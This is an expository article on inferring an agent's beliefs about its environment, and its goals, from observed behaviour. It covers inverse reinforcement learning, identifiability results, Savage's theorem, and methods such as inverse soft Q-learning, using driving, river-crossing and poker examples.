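# Inferring an agent's internal model of its environment from its behaviour

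## What an observer sees and what an agent believes

People, animals and machines choose actions based on the results they expect, and those expectations can be wrong. Researchers in machine learning, economics and cognitive science have tried to infer these expectations from behaviour. An observer watches an agent, meaning anything that chooses actions to achieve a goal, and tries to infer how the agent believes its environment responds to those actions. Most of the methods began as ways of inferring an agent's goals, and for a long time their designers assumed that the agent's beliefs about its environment were correct.

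Suppose a driver approaches a junction on an icy road, brakes at the usual spot and slides over the line. Stopping distances on ice or snow can be ten times as long as on a dry road, according to the British Highway Code's *Driving in adverse weather conditions*. An observer at the roadside learns how the road behaves from the slide. The observer also learns something about the driver from when the brake lights came on, since the driver evidently expected a much shorter stop. The length of the slide adds nothing about what the driver expected, because a driver who knew all about the ice and braked at the same spot on a dare would have slid just as far.

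An experiment can separate what an observer sees from what an agent believes. In *Effects of road surface appearance and low friction warning systems* (2009), 75 people drove in a simulator on roads with both visible and invisible ice. Without a warning, they drove more slowly on a slippery stretch that looked icy than on stretches that looked dry. With a low-friction warning, they also slowed down on the stretch that looked like asphalt. The friction was the same with or without the warning, so the drivers slowed down because the warning changed what they expected.

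### The decision process, with two sets of dynamics

The standard description of such a situation is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states s (where the car is and how fast it is going), a set of actions a (brake, coast) and the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The probabilities P are the true dynamics.

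A reward function and a discount factor describe what the agent wants. The reward function r(s, a), which economists call utility, measures how much the agent values taking action a in state s. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight, so a reward two steps away counts γ² times as much as the same reward now. The agent's policy π(a | s) is its rule for acting, which may be random, and gives the probability that it takes action a in state s. An observer estimates the policy from choice probabilities, the frequencies with which the agent takes each action in each state.

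In the textbook version the agent plans with P itself. Describing the driver on ice requires a second set of probabilities, T(s′ | s, a), called the internal dynamics model, which is the agent's own and possibly false version of P. The driver uses T to decide when to brake, but the car moves according to P. *Dynamic Decisions under Subjective Expectations* (An, Hu and Xiao, 2018) builds the same split into the standard economic model of choice over time. The only conditions it places on the agent's beliefs are that they are proper probabilities and that they stay fixed. The second condition rules out learning, so it suits a driver with settled habits better than one driving in winter for the first time.

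One could also say that the driver understood the physics of ice but didn't know there was any on the road, which would be a mistake about a hidden state. If the state description leaves out the road surface, that mistake also becomes a mistake about the probabilities of what happens after braking.

### How beliefs reach the choice of action

Beliefs affect actions through a quantity Q(s, a), the long-run value that the agent expects from taking action a in state s and following its policy afterwards. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, take the usual equations for Q and put the internal dynamics model where the true dynamics ordinarily stand. With rewards that depend on the state and action, the equations are:

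π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σₐ′ exp(Q(s, a′))

The first line is the softmax choice rule. An action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its expected long-run value, and the sum underneath, over all available actions a′, makes the probabilities add up to one. An action worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. The agent therefore makes mistakes, cheap ones often and expensive ones rarely. (A scale parameter that divides every Q sets how often; here it is 1.)

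The second line is the soft Bellman equation. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state s′, averaged over next states using the probabilities T that the agent believes. The third line defines V(s), the value of being in a state, as a softened maximum over the actions available there. This value is at least that of the best action and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions.

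Although Q appears on both sides of the equations, by way of V, they have exactly one solution. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves this for the version with true dynamics by showing that, from any starting guess at Q, each application of the equations multiplies the error by at most γ. The proof requires only that the transition probabilities be valid, so it holds for T as well. A reward function, an internal dynamics model and a discount factor therefore determine the policy completely.

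With invented numbers, braking early always works but has a value of −1 to the driver because it loses time. Braking late has a value of 0 if the car doesn't slide and −10 if it does. This example ignores discounting and whatever happens after the junction. A driver who believes the chance of a slide is 1% values late braking at −0.1 and early braking at −1, and by the softmax rule brakes late on about 71% of approaches. A driver who believes the chance is 50% values late braking at −5 and brakes late about 2% of the time. If the true chance is 50%, both drivers slide on half of the occasions when they brake late, so their records differ only in how often they brake late.

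The same separation holds in general. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, write the probability of a recorded sequence of states and actions as the probability of its first state times, for every step t,

π(aₜ | sₜ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with two groups of terms. The agent's reward function and internal dynamics model T enter only through the policy terms, and the true dynamics P enter only through the transition terms. Fitting a model to observed transitions, the triples of state, action and next state, maximises only the second group, so the estimate approaches P however mistaken the agent is. As Reddy and colleagues point out, the usual way of learning dynamics requires examples of next states, and the next state that the user expected may never have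 occurred.

If the agent's beliefs are accurate, T equals P, and its choices also carry information about the world. Herman and colleagues use this to draw conclusions about transitions that nobody observed. For example, a stranger who follows a local driver down a hill and sees them brake a hundred metres early has good reason to suspect ice ahead.

### Inferring rewards, and the assumption about beliefs

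Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds a good policy by trial and error. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell introduced it in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, as a way to teach a machine a skill from demonstrations and to find out what reward function a natural system is optimising. Rawat and Rust (2026) write in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the largest published real-world application they know of is in Google Maps. Engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

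Economists had already encountered much the same problem in dynamic discrete choice, the study of people who choose repeatedly among a few options while considering the future. They want the utility function mainly to predict behaviour under untried policies. Denmark, for instance, has long taxed new cars at some of the highest rates in the world, so past data give little indication of what a lower rate would do. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated Danish consumers' preferences under the existing tax and then computed what would happen under others. It found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would make most citizens better off, increase revenue and reduce carbon emissions.

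The two fields explain random-looking choices differently. In dynamic discrete choice, the agent always takes the best action, but its reward includes small shocks that only it sees. In the closest version of inverse reinforcement learning, the agent chooses at random on purpose, because its objective includes a bonus for spreading its choices across actions. Kang proves that if the shocks follow a Gumbel (type 1 extreme value) distribution and the bonus is scaled to match, both accounts give the same softmax rule and the same Q, so an observer cannot distinguish them from any number of recorded states and actions.

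Both fields also usually assume rational expectations, setting T equal to P. An and colleagues call this assumption ubiquitous in their field. It is attractive because it removes a large unknown, the agent's internal dynamics model. In a problem with 10 states and 3 actions, the policy has 20 free numbers (two for each state, since the three probabilities add up to one), while an unrestricted internal dynamics model has 270. Under rational expectations, the observer can estimate all 270 from recorded transitions and concentrate on the reward.

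Another, substantive defence of assuming accurate expectations is that people learn, and a generation could come to have such expectations by watching the one before it. An and colleagues, citing the economist Charles Manski, say this fails if a large shock changes the dynamics between the generations or if the younger one cannot see the older one's full history. They also cite survey evidence that people's beliefs about their own mortality differ substantially from actuarial tables, and that the discrepancy leads the young to save 30% too little. The most common alternative to assuming what people expect is to ask them, but few datasets include the answers, and it is too late to collect them for historical datasets.

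Newer "model-free" methods of inverse reinforcement learning still assume rational expectations, as Rawat and Rust point out, even though they work directly from recorded transitions and never estimate transition probabilities. They value an action by what came next in the data, which matches what the agent expected only if the agent was right.

An observer who is wrong about an agent's beliefs will also draw wrong conclusions about its goals. Suppose the observer assumes that the driver who brakes late on 71% of approaches knows the true 50% chance of a slide. The softmax rule then fits the driver's behaviour only if the penalty for a slide is 0.2 units, a fiftieth of the real figure. The observer concludes that the driver hardly minds sliding through junctions, and predicts that a warning sign would make no difference because the driver supposedly already knows the risk. Reddy and colleagues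 make the general point that standard methods learn incorrect reward functions when applied to people who are mistaken about the dynamics.

### What unlimited data could settle

Whether the observer can do better depends on two things that are easy to confuse: the amount of data, and whether even the exact frequency of late braking would settle the question. Ten approaches to the junction give a rough idea of how often the driver brakes late, and a thousand give a good one. The second condition is called identification. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind, under stated assumptions, determine it uniquely. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, counts more than two dozen terms that economists use for identification. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) traces the separation of identification from sampling error to Koopmans's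 original definition of 1949.

With the driver's cost of a slide unknown, the believed chance of a slide is not identified. A frequency of 71% fits a belief of 1% with a cost of 10, a belief of 50% with a cost of 0.2, and endless combinations in between. Another million approaches would leave every one of them standing, and so would a cleverer estimator, because the trouble is in the model. (The general proofs, which cover whole reward functions and sets of dynamics, say the same on a larger scale.)

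A quantity is partially identified when data and assumptions narrow it to a set, which *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) defines as smaller than the logical range of possibilities but larger than a single point. If the observer assumes only that a slide lowers this driver's utility by between 5 and 20 units, the choice probabilities put the believed chance of a slide between 0.5% and 2%. The observer cannot tell where in that range the belief lies, but can say with some confidence that the driver is badly wrong about a road where the true chance is 50%. That can be enough to decide whether to put up a warning sign.

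### Three things that "the agent's model" might mean

The true dynamics are the easiest of the three targets to define, and an observer who sees enough transitions can estimate them without any theory of the agent. The second target is the model the agent acts *as if* it held, meaning a T that reproduces the agent's choice probabilities when put into the equations above with the agent's reward function. The third is a representation inside the agent, in a driver's brain or a neural network's weights, that encodes what follows from what.

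Behaviour is direct evidence about the second. Inferring the third from the second is often reasonable. Reddy and colleagues motivate their method with evidence that people use internal models in motor control and planning, and with a classic finding that people's judgments about projectiles tend to ignore or underestimate inertia. But T can fit an agent's behaviour well even if the agent contains nothing resembling it. Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state and adjusts it after every step, using the reward and the state that followed. It stores no transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust describe a variant, soft Q-learning, that converges to exactly the softmax policy above, with the true dynamics in place of T. An observer who fitted an internal dynamics model to the trained agent could get a perfect match even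 though the agent contains no such model.

A driver may be able to recite the Highway Code's figure for ice, and so have it stored somewhere, yet still brake at the usual spot as if the road were dry. Another driver might have no expectations about the road and brake at the same lamp-post every day out of habit. On an ordinary morning, the two would look identical from the roadside. Their behaviour might differ if each had a wedding cake on the back seat, because a driver who plans would have a reason to brake earlier and more gently, while one acting purely on habit would still wait for the lamp-post.

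## Why one pattern of behaviour fits many beliefs and goals

In an environment with 5 states and 2 actions, an agent's policy has 5 free numbers, one for each state. An observer who knows the policy exactly wants to infer 51 unknowns from those 5 numbers. Ten of the unknowns are rewards, one for each action in each state. Another 40 are the free probabilities in the internal dynamics model, which has 10 rows of 5 probabilities. The last is the discount factor.

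Rawat and Rust count slightly differently. Their formula, 1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A|, gives 56 unknowns, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. They treat the reward of one action in each state as known, which removes 5 unknowns, and they count all 50 transition probabilities, including the 10 that can be calculated from the others. On either count, the gap widens as the environment grows. With 100 states and 2 actions, the policy has 100 free numbers and the internal dynamics model has 19,800.

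The count doesn't show which unknowns are in trouble. For that, divide the softmax rule for one action by the same rule for another and take logarithms:

log(π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the two actions, which the observer can work out from choice probabilities, and the right-hand side is the difference between the two action values. Behaviour therefore reveals how much better the agent thinks one action is than the other, but not how good it thinks either is. An agent that expects 3 from one action and 2 from the other behaves exactly like one that expects 103 and 102. Each Q also weights rewards by the agent's beliefs about their probability, so a difference of 1 could come from a likely small gain or an unlikely large one.

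### A river crossing

An agent on a riverbank can try to cross or stay put. Staying and failing to cross are both worth 0 to it, while a successful crossing brings a prize worth R. The agent believes it will succeed with probability p, so an attempt is worth pR. The observer sees the agent attempt the crossing 73% of the time. The log-odds of 73% are 1, so pR = 1.

The observer can't tell from this behaviour whether the agent is certain of winning a prize worth 1, gives itself an even chance of a prize worth 2, or gives itself one chance in ten of a prize worth 10. As with the driver on ice, counting the successes would show only the true chance of success, which may differ from the chance the agent believes it has.

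Now suppose the observer can add a bonus and knows that the agent values it at 1. The table gives the attempt rates that the softmax rule predicts.

| Believed chance p | Prize R | No bonus | Bonus for success | Bonus for any attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 88% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 73% | 82% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 73% | 75% | 88% |

A bonus for success separates the three agents because it raises the log-odds by p. An agent that expects to fail nine times out of ten has little reason to care about the bonus.

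A bonus for attempting raises the log-odds of an attempt by 1 under every pair of belief and goal, so it can't show an observer which pair is right. The observer can still predict what a subsidy on attempts would do, because the attempt rate would be 88% under any of the pairs. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that ambiguity does no harm in an application where every explanation that fits the data leads to the same result. Rawat and Rust likewise cite econometric work finding that whole classes of predictions hold even though the underlying rewards and beliefs remain uncertain.

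So far the observer has known how noisy the agent's choices are. Now let the noise scale λ, which divides every Q, be unknown as well. The log-odds of an attempt are then:

- with no bonus, pR/λ
- with a bonus of 1 for success, p(R + 1)/λ
- with a bonus of 1 for any attempt, (pR + 1)/λ

Suppose the success bonus raises the attempt rate from 73% to 82%, which raises the log-odds from 1 to 1.5. The observer can still work out the prize, because dividing the original log-odds by the increase gives R = 2 whatever λ is. But the increase gives only the ratio p/λ = 0.5, which fits an agent with p = 0.5 and λ = 1, a noisier agent who is certain of success (p = 1, λ = 2), and a much less noisy agent who expects to fail (p = 0.1, λ = 0.2).

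The bonus for any attempt raises the log-odds of attempting by 1/λ, so the three agents would attempt the crossing 88%, 82% and more than 99% of the time. Dividing the success bonus's effect on the log-odds by the attempt bonus's effect gives p. An agent that is certain of success treats the two bonuses as equivalent, so its attempt rate is 82% under both.

### Rewards that the same behaviour fits

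The crossing is an easy case because the observer knew that staying and failing were both worth 0. Without such knowledge, an observer cannot recover the reward function, even one who fully knows the agent's internal dynamics model.

The reason comes from work on reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learning machine towards a goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, asked which additions leave the best policy unchanged. Their answer uses a potential Φ, an arbitrary number attached to each state. For rewards that depend on the state and action, the new reward is:

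r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

When the agent moves, it gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. Over a long path these gains and losses cancel, except for the potential of the starting state. Every plan from the same start therefore changes in value by the same amount, so the agent has no reason to switch. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, the only other change guaranteed to preserve the best plan is multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

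For agents that follow the softmax rule, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found every reward function that fits a given policy. With the noise scale set to 1, they all have the form:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The observer can choose any number v(s) for each state. Each choice gives exactly one reward function that fits the policy, and v(s) is then the agent's long-run value of being in state s. With 5 states and 2 actions, the policy therefore gives only 5 constraints on the 10 rewards, even though Cao and colleagues take the dynamics, the discount factor and the noise scale as known. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where the only other thing the observer cannot determine is the reward for events of probability zero.

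Suppose the agent on the riverbank believes it has an even chance of reaching the far side, where there is a prize of 2. If the potential is 2 on the far bank and 0 everywhere else, and there is no discounting, the formula removes the prize and adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the reward for attempting to cross. The new agent is rewarded only for trying to cross, not for reaching the far bank. Both agents make the attempt 73% of the time.

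Then someone builds a footbridge, and both agents know it always works. The agent that wants the prize now crosses 88% of the time, while the one that enjoys trying still crosses 73% of the time. Rawat and Rust point out that reward functions that predict the same behaviour under one set of transition probabilities generally predict different behaviour under another. An observer who picked the wrong reward function would have predicted the agent's behaviour perfectly until the bridge opened.

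The disagreement can be far larger if rewards may also depend on where the agent ends up. Skalse and colleagues show that one can then raise the reward for one outcome and lower it for another, as long as the average stays the same. For example, a reward of 102 for reaching the far bank and −100 for being swept back also averages 1 at even odds. If the believed chance of success rises to 60%, an agent with these rewards attempts the crossing practically every time, and if it falls to 40%, practically never. The agent with the plain prize of 2 would still attempt it 77% or 69% of the time, respectively. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the disagreement has no limit, since a reward function that fitted the old behaviour perfectly can take any value wherever the new dynamics differ from the old.

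All of this assumed that the observer knew T, but the formula of Cao and colleagues works for any T. For any internal dynamics model, however unrealistic, it gives a reward function that fully explains the observed policy. So if the reward function could be anything, an observer can't rule out any belief about the dynamics from the agent's policy in a single environment.

One reward function fits all beliefs at once. Setting v to 0 everywhere leaves r = log π, which on the riverbank means a reward of −0.31 for attempting and −1.31 for staying. Every future state is then worth 0 to the agent, so its beliefs about where it will end up don't affect what it does. Rawat and Rust describe this as a trivial estimator that reproduces the behaviour exactly but differs from the true rewards.

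### What economists settle in advance

The economist John Rust stated in 1994 that dynamic discrete choice models are generically not identified, meaning that observed choices alone don't determine a unique model. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) then worked out exactly how much more must be known or assumed to identify one.

Magnac and Thesmar assume rational expectations, which makes the observer's task considerably easier. The observer must still supply the discount factor, the distribution of the hidden shocks to the agent's tastes, and the agent's present and future utility from one reference action. Given these, exactly one set of utilities fits the choice probabilities. With a different discount factor or reference utility, another set can fit just as well. Magnac and Thesmar trace part of this ambiguity to Charles Manski, who showed in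 1993 that any model of a forward-looking agent has an equivalent in which the agent ignores the future. One such equivalent gives the agent the reward r = log π.

Researchers make their most casual assumption about the reference action, often by setting the utility of doing nothing to 0. Rawat and Rust call this far from innocuous. Suppose the agent on the riverbank correctly believes it has an even chance of crossing, but also likes sitting on the bank, which is worth 0.5 to it. An attempt must then be worth 1.5 to explain the 73%, so the prize is worth 3. An observer who sets the value of staying to 0 concludes that the prize is worth 2 and predicts that 88% will use the new footbridge, when the correct figure is 92%. The error is small in this case, but the observer could not have detected even a large one from the original data.

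### When the agent may also plan badly

The results so far allow the agent to have false beliefs about the world but assume that it plans sensibly from them, apart from some noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner includes the agent's biases, forgetfulness, limited foresight and false beliefs, so an internal dynamics model is part of a planner.

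One of their examples is a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house and has to call or fold. Bob can beat her only with one particular pair of cards, but he has been playing as if he had it. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to hold those cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but calling is sensible under both.

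Without any restriction on planners, every reward function fits every policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed policy. Most of the paper explains why preferring simpler explanations, which is how scientists usually rule out contrived ones like this planner, doesn't solve the problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. Running a planner on its reward function gives the policy, so no pair of planner and reward function that fits the policy can be much simpler than the policy. But some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. In one, the planner ignores rewards and the reward is 0 for everything. In another, the planner picks the action with the largest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the agent actually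 does. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that taking computing time into account as well doesn't rule out these pairs.

Behaviour also stays the same if we reverse the sign of the true reward function and give it to a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward function it receives. This combination is more troubling because its program is longer by little more than two minus signs, so we can't determine whether Alice wants to win or lose money by preferring simpler explanations.

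These proofs depend on the programming language, because one could invent a language in which the true pair has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that any reasonable language can express something like a minus sign in little code, which seems fair. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the true pair is more complex than the absurd ones, and argue that an accurate account of human irrationality has to contain a great deal of detail. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to get both the effect and this difference right. The conjecture may well be true, but the case against simplicity does not depend on it, because the reversed pair is about as complex as the true one either way.

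*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the same result, observes that two theories with identical predictions are equally useful for prediction, even if one seems less likely at the outset. But the choice between theories matters when they describe someone's preferences, because people want to act on those preferences. For example, a financial adviser who decided that Alice wanted to lose money would predict her play perfectly but give her terrible advice.

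Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring preferences. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions not learned from observation, which they call normative assumptions. An example would be that someone who loses at chess was usually trying to win. The hope is that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, would be enough to work out people's other preferences.

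The softmax rule is a structural assumption that excludes planners that ignore rewards or pursue their opposite, and it attributes all of the agent's systematic mistakes to its internal dynamics model. But any belief is still possible if the rewards are unconstrained, as with the formula of Cao and colleagues. Even the bonus experiment on the riverbank relies on an assumption about planning. If the noise scale is 1 and the agent is certain of success but counts only half of any bonus, a success bonus of 1 raises its log-odds by 0.5. An observer who assumes that the agent counts the whole bonus will then conclude that it believes it has a 50% chance of success.

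Any assumption about how people plan will be wrong to some extent. One alternative is to learn the planner from data, but Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 and met significant practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate also cite a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, who found that a wrong model of how people choose can cause large errors in the inferred rewards, but that better models reduce them. This seems the more encouraging reply to Armstrong and Mindermann, because it means an observer can gain something from a better theory of human irrationality even though the theory will never be complete.

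### Savage's theorem and state-dependent utility

Decision theorists knew a version of this problem long before inverse reinforcement learning existed. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if an agent's preferences among bets satisfy a short list of axioms, the agent behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. Savage's theorem appears to deliver just what the observer wants, a single set of probabilities and a utility function that is unique apart from its zero point and unit. But the probabilities are unique only on the condition that the utility of an outcome doesn't depend on the state. ("State" here means a way the world might turn out, such as rain or sunshine.)

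Suppose a football fan is indifferent between a ticket that pays £10 if her team wins and one that pays £10 if it loses. If £10 is worth the same to her either way, she thinks the team has a 50% chance of winning. But she may need cheering up after a defeat, which would make £10 worth twice as much to her then. In that case she thinks the team has a two-thirds chance of winning, because 2/3 × 1 = 1/3 × 2. Her choices depend only on the product of probability and utility in each state, so doubling one and halving the other would not change what she chooses.

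Savage's axioms don't exclude such a fan. They require her to rank outcomes in the same order in every state, and she does, since she prefers £10 to nothing whether the team wins or loses. But they cannot establish that gaining £10 matters equally to her in both states. Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind responded in 1983 by adding another kind of data, the preferences the agent would have if the states had stated probabilities. Jacques Drèze instead studied agents who can influence which state occurs.

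The same difficulty arises at the riverbank. The agent receives the success bonus on the far side, where it already has its prize and may care less about a little extra. If the bonus is worth half as much to the agent there as on the near side, comparing the two bonuses gives p/2 instead of p. An agent that believes its chance of success is 1/2 then appears to believe it is 1/4.

Duraj (2018), in *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, considers an employer at a job fair who hires applicants from one group more often than from another, although members of both groups do the job well half of the time. The employer may wrongly believe that the first group is better at the job, or may prefer to have its members around, and either would produce the gap in hiring. Duraj shows that an analyst can tell these explanations apart with a record of choices from many different sets of options and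 of how the work turned out. The analyst infers the employer's beliefs from the choices and checks them against the outcomes. The method assumes that utility doesn't depend on the outcome state in Savage's sense, and that the options on offer don't affect what the employer privately knows.

### Information that can break the tie

The most direct way to narrow down the possible explanations is to know what the agent stands to gain or lose. In an experiment, bonuses can establish this, and in a game the rules may. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server wants to win the game and gave a win the value 1 and a loss the value 0. They could then infer how servers think the direction of a serve affects their chances of winning, given some reasonable restrictions on the form of those beliefs. The assumption suits professional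 tennis because players rarely serve for any reason other than to win.

Knowing some of the agent's beliefs can help too. The strongest assumption, rational expectations, is that all the agent's beliefs about its environment are correct. A milder one is that its beliefs are correct where it has had plenty of practice. Some methods use such partial knowledge to recover beliefs and goals together.

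The observer may also watch the same agent in another environment. Cao and colleagues prove that an agent's behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines its rewards up to a constant, but only if the observer knows the dynamics the agent assumes when it plans in each. In the riverbank example, the observer would need to know whether the agent trusts the footbridge.

Finally, the observer may be able to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call in the hand described, but anyone who reads the code can see which Alice is trying to win the money. This depends on the variable labelled as her chance of winning really representing that chance, and the variables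 in a human brain have no labels.

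## Recovering beliefs when the goal is known

In the riverbank example, the observer couldn't tell a confident agent with a small prize from a doubtful agent with a large one. An observer who knows that the prize is worth 2 to the agent can work out what the agent believes. The agent attempts the crossing 73% of the time, so an attempt must be worth 1 to it, and it must believe that it has an even chance of success. Several research groups have used this idea to study students, computer game players, monkeys and tennis professionals.

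One known prize is enough to recover the agent's belief in the riverbank example only because an attempt can end in two ways. Suppose the current may also carry the agent to an island, which has a prize worth 1. If the agent believes it will reach the far bank with probability p and the island with probability q, an attempt is worth 2p + q. The observer knows that 2p + q = 1, but several beliefs fit this equation. The agent might give the far bank a 50% chance and the island none, give the far bank 25% and the island 50%, or be certain that it will land on the island.

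If the prizes were moved so that the island was worth 2 and the far bank nothing, the three agents would attempt the crossing 50%, 88% and 73% of the time. Their beliefs about the river would stay the same, so each new arrangement of prizes gives the observer another equation for the same unknowns.

### Choosing from a list of misconceptions

The simplest method is to list some internal dynamics models that the agent might hold and see which one makes its actions most probable. Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths (2012), in *Inferring learners' knowledge from observed actions*, proposed this as a way to diagnose students' misconceptions. It suits educational games, where the goal is clear and the designers can often guess what students will get wrong. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each candidate T:

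P(T | actions) ∝ P(T) × Πₜ π_T(aₜ | sₜ)

P(T) is the probability that the observer initially gave the candidate T, and π_T is the policy of an agent that wants to win the game and believes T. Suppose the agent on the riverbank wants a prize of 2 and believes that its chance of success is either 90% or 10%. By the softmax rule, it attempts the crossing 86% of the time if it believes the chance is 90%, and 55% of the time if it believes the chance is 10%. After seeing five attempts in a row, an observer who initially thought the two beliefs equally likely should be 90% sure that the agent believes its chance is 90%.

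*Inferring learners' knowledge from their actions* (2015) showed in two laboratory experiments that the approach could recover people's beliefs in a simple environment. The approach's main limitation, as Reddy and colleagues point out, is that it can only choose from a list of candidate beliefs. It will match a student with an unlisted misconception to whichever listed one best predicts the student's actions. That may be good enough for teaching, since a teacher can only prepare hints for mistakes that someone has thought of.

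### Inverse soft Q-learning

Reddy and colleagues replaced the list with a model with adjustable parameters. Their algorithm, inverse soft Q-learning, needs recordings of a person acting in several tasks that have the same dynamics but different, known rewards. Each task i has its own action values Qᵢ, because the value of pressing a button depends on what the person is trying to reach. All the tasks share one internal dynamics model T, which the algorithm assumes doesn't change during the recordings.

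The softmax rule turns each Qᵢ into probabilities for the person's actions. With nothing else to constrain them, the Qᵢ could fit the actions perfectly without revealing anything about T. The soft Bellman equation supplies the connection. For any proposed Qᵢ and T, one can calculate how far they are from satisfying it:

δᵢ(s, a) = Qᵢ(s, a) − Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) [Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γ Vᵢ(s′)]

This Bellman error, δᵢ, is the difference between the value assigned to an action and the value implied by the known reward Rᵢ and the believed dynamics T. Here the reward may also depend on the next state. Ideally, the algorithm would find the Qᵢ and T that make the recorded actions as probable as possible while keeping every δᵢ at exactly zero.

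That is a hard problem to solve exactly, so Reddy and colleagues used the penalty method, which allows some error but charges for it. The algorithm minimises:

− Σ log πᵢ(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δᵢ(s, a)²

The first sum runs over all recorded actions and is small when those actions are probable. The second runs over every task, state and action, and penalizes violations of the Bellman equation with a weight set by the constant ρ. When there are infinitely many states, the algorithm checks only a sample of them, taken from the paths of an agent that acts at random. It also assumes that the person expects a single next state after each action, which avoids averaging over many possible ones.

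In the published reviews of Reddy and colleagues' paper, one reviewer called the penalty method simple but inefficient and unstable. Another objected that the formula describes two competing objectives, since nothing forces the errors to zero. If ρ is too small, the Qᵢ can follow quirks in the recorded actions that no internal dynamics model would produce. The algorithm then fits T to those quirks, because T enters the formula only through the errors.

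Rawat and Rust survey other ways economists handle the same constraint. The oldest, the nested fixed point algorithm, solves the Bellman equation for every set of parameters it tries, so there is no error to penalise, but it becomes very slow when there are many states. In 2024, Luo and Sang used a penalty much like the one above and proved that their method finds the right parameters, provided that the function approximating Q becomes more flexible as the data grow. In 2026, Oğuz and Bray found a way to avoid solving the equation repeatedly and reported speedups of up to a thousandfold. Economists mostly use these methods to estimate rewards under rational expectations. To look for false beliefs, they would have to give the agent's T its own parameters, separate from those of the true dynamics.

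### Why one task is not enough

Imagine a person moving a marker around a grid of 7 by 7 squares with four keys. The target is to the right, but the person presses the left key. If there is only one task, a model in which the left key makes the marker jump straight to the target explains this perfectly. Reddy and colleagues describe the extreme case as a model that always predicts the best possible next state, whatever the person does. (Strictly, a person who believed this would have no reason to prefer one key to another. The model that fits best sends the marker to the target after the keys the person pressed, and somewhere worse after the others.)

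More tasks make such explanations harder to sustain. Any of the 49 squares can be the target, but the person has only four keys, so from a given square they will press the same key for a dozen or so different targets. A jump to one of those targets would be a poor way to reach most of the others, while a single step in their general direction helps with all of them.

A policy for one task has 147 free numbers here, while an unrestricted internal dynamics model has 9,408. Even the policies for all 49 tasks provide only 7,203. This count is a rough guide, because probabilities can't be negative, which rules out many of the models that would otherwise fit. But it suggests that the observer should also restrict the beliefs the agent is assumed to be able to hold.

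Reddy and colleagues do this with what they call an action-intent prior. It assumes that the person expects each action to do what some available action really does:

T(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b P(s′ | s, b) f(b | s, a)

Here f(b | s, a) is the probability that a person who takes action a in state s expects the real effect of action b. This exactly describes someone who has mixed up the left and down keys. It also rules out jumps, because no real key makes the marker jump. The number of unknowns falls from 9,408 to 588.

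The restriction also excludes some beliefs that people hold. For example, the driver on ice expects to stop within the usual distance. If no action on ice would stop the car that quickly, the formula cannot represent this belief, however many approaches to the junction the observer records. The prior is therefore better suited to people who confuse the controls than to people who misjudge the physics.

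### Tests on simulated users

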